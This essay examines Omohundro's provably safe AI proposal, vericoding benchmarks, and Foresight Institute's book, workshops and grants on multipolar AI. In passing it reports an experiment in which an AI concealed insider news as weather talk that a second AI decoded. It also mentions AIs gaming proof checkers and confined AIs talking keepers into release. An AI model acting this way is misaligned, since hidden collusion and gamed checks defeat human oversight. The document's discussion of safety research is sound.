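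Omohundro's main reply was that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to prove things about arbitrary objects, and can use bounds that are certain to contain the real behavior instead of simulating every detail. He also argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity already give a complete formal account of everyday phenomena. One commenter supported him on the physics but probably agreed with his critics about verification. Another pointed out that scientists rarely derive the behavior of materials from those theories. They use different approximations for optical fibers, friction and fluids, and take many of the numbers from experiments. A proof about a lock or a synthesizer would have to use these approximations, so a complete account of the fundamental physics doesn't answer the objection.

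One of Omohundro's examples is Rowhammer, an attack that works on many memory chips, where repeatedly reading certain locations can flip bits in neighboring rows. A proof about software would miss this attack if it assumed that memory changes only when the software writes to it. Omohundro proposes adding the physics of the chip to the model and generating code that provably avoids the dangerous patterns. That works for known attacks, but each new one may require extending the model again.

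One project on his list with Goldhaber, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, would test the idea cheaply. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no one would produce such a lock, and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design with at least three working copies. If there is one, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started. Omohundro declined to bet and said he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would.

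### Can large neural networks be verified?

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They want to use neural networks to discover knowledge and then deploy it in ordinary, verified programs. They think neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that ordinary programs could run what the networks have learned just as well.

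Either the AI would write down what it knows as code, or a second AI would extract the algorithm from the first one's network. According to the paper, the first method may require an AI that is already AGI, which could be too late. The second method has worked on small cases. In his 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned its algorithm into Python, and his team then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He called it a toy example, and a program that did what a language model does would be far more complex.

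A commenter under the project list raised the difficulty of bounding what a large network might output. Omohundro illustrated the problem with x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated can only place it between −1 and 1. Over a large network, these overestimates can grow until the bounds are useless. He thought better provers could tighten the bounds, but said his approach didn't depend on that. Instead, the AI would have to produce a program or plan with a proof of safety. If it couldn't, he said, it had "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

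The commenter replied that this would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every potentially dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds likewise doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The disagreement is partly about how much effort the approach takes. Making proofs easier to produce would help Omohundro's side, but not for tasks that nobody can write a specification for, such as giving good advice.

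### What AI can now prove

The best-known figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. "Vericoding" means having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The researchers collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine general-purpose models on a large part of them. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. An attempt counted only if the proof passed and the model hadn't used a known trick, such as a command that switches off the checker.

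| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark (2025) presented the middle column in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI on 30 November 2025. Those numbers pool the successes of all nine models, so no single model did as well. Most solutions took fewer than 100 lines of code. The researchers inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In those cases the AI had proved something other than what the task's designers intended.

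These results are now over a year old, and AI has improved a lot since then. The developers of *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library written by hand in C, set out to prove that the code meets its specification and is secure. They report that this would have been prohibitively difficult until recently, and that the language models available in 2026 changed that.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. On 21 November, Lean's community certified it as correct after several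 independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

This strongly supports one premise of the proposal, that AI can produce proofs that had eluded mathematicians and that people can trust without reading every line. In August 2024 Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which now looks cautious. But the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, mathematicians had long agreed on what it means, and it involves no physical objects. The proof therefore gives no evidence that people can specify safety or build accurate models of laboratories and chips.

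A smaller case from earlier in 2026 shows the difference. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program that AI agents had proved correct. Claude then tested it with 105 million runs and found two bugs, both in parts the proof didn't cover.

### From liability to contracts

In November 2025 Omohundro applied the proposal to law in *Regulating AGI*. He argues that liability, which lets victims sue a company for harm, can work for today's AI but will fail for AGI. A court has to know who caused the harm, but an AGI that can break into computers could erase the records, and anyone can modify an openly released model on a home computer and run it anonymously. Victims can also sue only after the damage is done, which is little use if it is catastrophic.

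He is just as critical of keeping "humans in the loop", because people think too slowly to supervise an AGI and those with the power to approve its actions become targets for manipulation and blackmail. He prefers "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people set the rules beforehand and a provable contract stands between the AGI and whatever it acts on. The AGI can then remain a neural network that nobody understands, since it has to prove only that each action follows the rules.

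Omohundro expects AI to help translate textbooks and safety manuals into formal language, but says that formalizing each field will still take enormous effort. He suggests that bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, could write shared contracts for security and correctness. This partly explains how his 2016 remark that the whole world should decide on its future might work in practice, although a standards agency represents a much narrower group. The essay is less clear about how governments would get contracts into every device that matters. Omohundro acknowledges that hardware is costly to replace and hard to secure once an adversary has physical access to it.

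Omohundro has presented the proposal mostly to audiences concerned with AI safety and the future. After the MIT conference, he discussed it in *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, of which Tegmark is president. He also spoke to London Futurists and at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. No talk on the proposal at a Foresight event has been found, but the 2023 paper cites Foresight once, for a seminar by the biologist Kevin Esvelt on preventing the synthesis of dangerous DNA.

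## What Foresight's book, workshops and grants took from his ideas

The book-club meeting on chapter 9 of *Gaming the Future* almost certainly took place on Sunday 19 June 2022. In its May newsletter, Foresight Institute (2022) scheduled Trent McConaghy for that date, a week after Gernot Heiser of seL4 and a week before the final meeting. Chapter 8 covers Heiser's field, computer security, and chapter 10 is the book's last, so chapter 9 fits the 19th. Omohundro wasn't yet on the schedule, but the June newsletter, Foresight Institute's *Molecular Machines Workshop, Forbes article on Foresight's work & NFT exhibition*, lists him and McConaghy among the guests of the last few weeks. The session looks older than it is because Omohundro's biography still had him at Facebook, nearly eight months after the company became Meta.

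The meetings lasted two hours and were for paying subscribers to the online edition. In their invitation, Duettmann, Peterson and Miller called it a "living book" and offered a weekly bounty for ideas that would improve it, so a guest could in principle have changed the text. It is unknown whether Omohundro did. No transcript of the recording has turned up, and Foresight's listing has only the speakers' biographies, so it does not show what either man argued or whether Omohundro agreed with the chapter.

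### AIs as new players

The chapter, which the Foresight Institute publishes online, starts from the danger of an "AGI singleton", a single AGI that dominates the world. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think that merely expecting one is dangerous. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and a government that believes a rival is about to control the world through AGI has a reason to attack first. That would be true even if AGI were impossible, as long as governments believed in it.

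If a singleton did arrive, people's future would depend on its goals, and philosophers have never agreed on what those goals should be. The authors also expect an AI's goals to shift in ways that are hard to predict. Evolution made parents care for their children because this helped pass on genes, but parents love their children for their own sake. An AI might likewise come to value its subgoals for their own sake.

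Their alternative is to bring many AIs into the system of voluntary cooperation that people already have. They regard civilization as a superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions to solve problems none could solve alone. It also serves human interests fairly well, since people usually agree to a deal only when they expect to gain from it. AIs would join with their own goals, and nobody would have to check those goals as long as the AIs could pursue them only through voluntary dealings.

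The dealings would stay voluntary largely because of computer security. Miller specializes in designs that let a program, however clever, use only the files, devices and other programs it has been given access to. The players would also restrain each other, as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. A player that is small compared with everyone else combined usually gains more by keeping the rules than by fighting.

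The authors admit that this stops working if one player grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger. They recommend decentralization but don't explain how to stop a successful AI from growing. Omohundro's 2007 constitution did include a size cap for this purpose, but it had nobody to enforce it.

Collusion is another weakness, and the chapter has a good example, probably added after the book club. Researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it not to reveal the news, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. A human reader would have missed the message, but a second AI understood it and changed its investment advice. AIs that can coordinate like this may not keep each other in check. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post written about ten days after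 the last scheduled meeting, called the book "very optimistic" about AIs being cooperative, and the Microsoft example supports that view.

### Where the authors differ from Omohundro

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson differ from Omohundro most obviously over who holds power. They want a system that "never has to come to an agreement about any one thing". Omohundro's provable contracts require agreement on what each specification prohibits, and in the end states he described in 2024, all AIs operate under a single proven infrastructure.

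In practice the two positions are closer than that. About 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, proposed a defense against nanotechnology weapons made up of automatic monitors that would watch each other as well as everyone else. The monitors would have "an effective monopoly of force". No single government would run them, and nobody could opt out. The authors wanted an open design that all sides would switch on at the same moment, but conceded they had no simple answer if one side finished early and decided to strike.

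They also differ over enforcement. Under Omohundro's proposal, secure hardware acts only after checking a proof. Foresight's approach would limit what an AI can reach, then combine several weaker methods, such as inspecting its code, rewarding it for cooperating and watching what it does. Nobody would have to define harm in a formal language, which is the hardest part of Omohundro's proposal. But this approach gives up his guarantee, because an AI could still do damage with access that somebody had good reason to give it.

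Peterson and colleagues also disagree with Omohundro about how likely a confined superintelligence would be to talk its keepers into releasing it. Bostrom had warned that it might, and they answered that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us". Omohundro had taken the danger more seriously in his 2011 interview.

Omohundro's demand for proof is stricter than that of Foresight's authors. He wants a proof for every action that could be dangerous, while they want proofs for the software that everything else runs on. Their main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and they would extend the method to important smart contracts. In 2016 hackers exploited a bug in The DAO, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $60 million in Ethereum's currency. Peterson and colleagues thought the program should have had more code review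 or, preferably, a formal proof of correctness. Such a proof would have protected the money from that bug, but it wouldn't stop an AI from using a correct contract for a harmful purpose.

Omohundro and the Foresight authors both value proofs because a smarter attacker can't break a correct one. Peterson and colleagues made this argument about six years before Tegmark and Omohundro's joint paper, but Omohundro was already working on proven limits in 2011. The Foresight authors traced their case to seL4 and 1960s research on access control. Either side could have reached the argument independently.

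A proof about software is worth little if the chip's manufacturer has hidden a trap door in the chip. To get around this, Peterson and colleagues proposed running an open-source processor on a reprogrammable chip and randomizing its layout on each copy, so that tampering with the chips couldn't corrupt most of the processors. They estimated that this would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten. By their account, software security that costs even 3% more is very unlikely to be widely adopted. Omohundro needs tamper-proof hardware in every machine that could do serious harm, so he faces the same problem on a larger scale.

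They themselves hoped that secure software would develop alongside insecure software and eventually displace it, as personal computers did with mainframes. They thought cryptocurrency was a good place to start because thieves destroy badly written systems there early on.

### What they credit him for

The chapter cites Omohundro once, for the basic AI drives. It accepts his suggestion that any advanced intelligence will want to survive and acquire resources, then argues that predicting its goals beyond that is a "daunting problem". It leaves out his qualification that a system's own goals can counteract a drive.

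Near the end of the chapter, they return to the drives without naming him. They argue that an AI's drive for resources or survival is "not problematic" if the AI can satisfy it only through voluntary cooperation. Of all the uses Foresight's authors make of his work, this one matters most to their argument. It is also the one he would have had most reason to object to, because his chess machine has a reason to break any rule that gets in its way. Their answer has to be that security will hold, and they accept that the drives become dangerous once an AI can act without others' consent.

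*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* also cites him once, for the point that monitoring the world for hostile biotechnology would be very challenging. This is an odd use of the source, a 2014 article on autonomous technology in which he describes using formal methods to build limited systems that are provably safe. The paper doesn't cite the article when it argues for formally proved security, or in its discussion of AGI, where it mostly argues with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The acknowledgments thank a dozen people for comments, including Yudkowsky but not Omohundro.

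In 2024, Duettmann posted a simpler version of *Gaming the Future* on LessWrong. The introduction doesn't mention Omohundro, and neither do the acknowledgments, which list more than thirty people and are carried over from the original. The revised AI chapter may well keep the citation of his AI drives. Duettmann connects the book to d/acc, a movement associated with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that aims to speed up defensive technologies.

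The book most closely resembles Omohundro's work in a passage that doesn't cite him. Like his 2007 talk, it proposes that AIs keep each other in check and uses the American founders as an example. Its authors credit the idea to Drexler, one of Foresight's founders, who wrote in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that "AI systems can control AI systems". Omohundro knew Drexler's work well and used it in the same talk. Peterson and Miller may have heard Omohundro speak, but they could have got the idea from Drexler without him.

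Omohundro also worried that unenhanced people would lose out economically, and suggested special rights for humans. Peterson and colleagues, again drawing on Drexler, instead proposed giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, with most of it held in trust at first. They expected human skills to have little or no economic value once AGI was widespread. By the time of the book they were more hopeful, and argued that people might still trade with AIs that were better at everything.

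### The workshops of 2023 and 2024

Foresight took the book's themes into its technical meetings. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) describes a two-day meeting in July 2023 at the Internet Archive in San Francisco, with about sixty researchers, engineers and funders invited. After short talks, participants formed project groups and voted on the results. The winning projects were a tool for mapping arguments, a private AI assistant and a study of how to prevent AIs from colluding. The May 2024 meeting was similar in size and format.

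Evan Miyazono gave the two talks closest to provably safe AI. In 2023 he discussed formal verification and presented the Open Agency Architecture, in which people use a language model to help them specify the outcomes they want, and the AI must then act within constraints that people can modify. According to the Foresight Institute, his 2024 talk described software that would help users, engineers or regulators specify what an AI's output must be like, and "proof generators" that would then produce evidence that a proposed solution met the specification. He hoped to start with programs that don't crash and designed molecules that don't interact badly with specified parts of a cell.

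This is very close to Omohundro's scheme. The molecule example is open to the same objection as his DNA synthesizer, because the proof is useful only if someone has modeled the cell well enough.

Foresight's summaries of the two talks don't mention Omohundro, and David Dalrymple is a more direct source for the talks. Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture and led a British research program called Safeguarded AI, a term that appears in the summary of the 2024 talk. Miyazono's first talk came two months before Tegmark and Omohundro published their joint paper, so it can't have drawn on that. Whether the ideas came from Dalrymple or Omohundro matters less for the second talk, because the two had just published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* together. Omohundro may have influenced Miyazono through that paper, but so may any of its other co-authors.

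One of the seven project groups in 2024 worked on "proof-based safety". Its two members wanted a special language for stating and proving safety properties, and hoped to use it to detect unsafe models early. They planned to study large language models themselves, whereas Omohundro prefers to verify only what the models produce. They also reported that they lacked experts who knew both mathematical logic and AGI safety, as Omohundro does. Miyazono joined the cyber defense group, which planned to use AI to find and patch flaws in open-source software. This is a more modest aim than proving that the software has no flaws.

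Two other talks that year overlap with Omohundro's ideas. Dean Tribble argued that smart contracts could let AIs cooperate safely with strangers by enforcing the terms in code. He works at Agoric, where Miller is chief scientist, so Miller's work is enough to explain the overlap. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed building enforcement of AI agreements into chips, and compared this to disabling a stolen iPhone remotely. His proposal resembles the token-dependent chips that Omohundro and Tegmark had suggested. Tegmark is president of Aguirre's institute, which makes a connection plausible, but Foresight's summary doesn't credit Omohundro or Tegmark.

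### The grants

Foresight announced its AI Safety Grant at the 2023 workshop, citing the possibility that AGI would arrive sooner than people had thought. Duettmann and colleagues list three areas for the grant: neurotechnology, cryptography and security for AI, and safe multipolar scenarios. Neurotechnology includes whole brain emulation, in the hope of having software minds copied from humans on our side before an unaligned AGI appears. The security area includes methods of checking an AI system without exposing private data, but the list doesn't mention formal verification.

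The report on the 2024 workshop describes eleven grants in the security and multipolar areas, none for formal verification. The closest is probably Florian Tramèr's at ETH Zurich. He planned to define precisely what attackers can do to AI systems that rely on cryptography, and to break existing schemes whose designers hadn't defined this. That is mathematical work on security, but it doesn't aim to prove that an AI is safe. Other grants paid for security training, tests of how well language models can hack, and simulations of many AIs interacting.

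Omohundro's older idea appears in one of the grants. Keenan Pepper, an independent researcher, proposed studying simple AIs that are part of the environment they act on and so can affect their own workings. He argued that gaining back-door access to oneself is one of the "convergently instrumental goals", goals useful for many different tasks. This is the reasoning behind the basic AI drives, although the grant summary doesn't cite Omohundro. By 2024 the idea was so common in AI safety that Pepper could have learned it from many other sources.

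The list of grants dates from May 2024, so it doesn't rule out later grants for formal verification. In October 2024, Duettmann wrote that the book provides context for the grants, which suggests that the book's decentralized approach was still guiding them.

Foresight was still debating that approach in September 2025, when it released a four-hour conversation between Miller and Yudkowsky, moderated by Peterson. According to Play Podcasts' *Foresight Institute Radio*, Miller argued for spreading power widely and preserving human institutions, while Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if nobody controls AGI. They also discussed seL4 and Rowhammer, the memory-chip attack that Omohundro uses as an example. Rowhammer is well known in computer security, so discussing it isn't evidence that either man got it from Omohundro.
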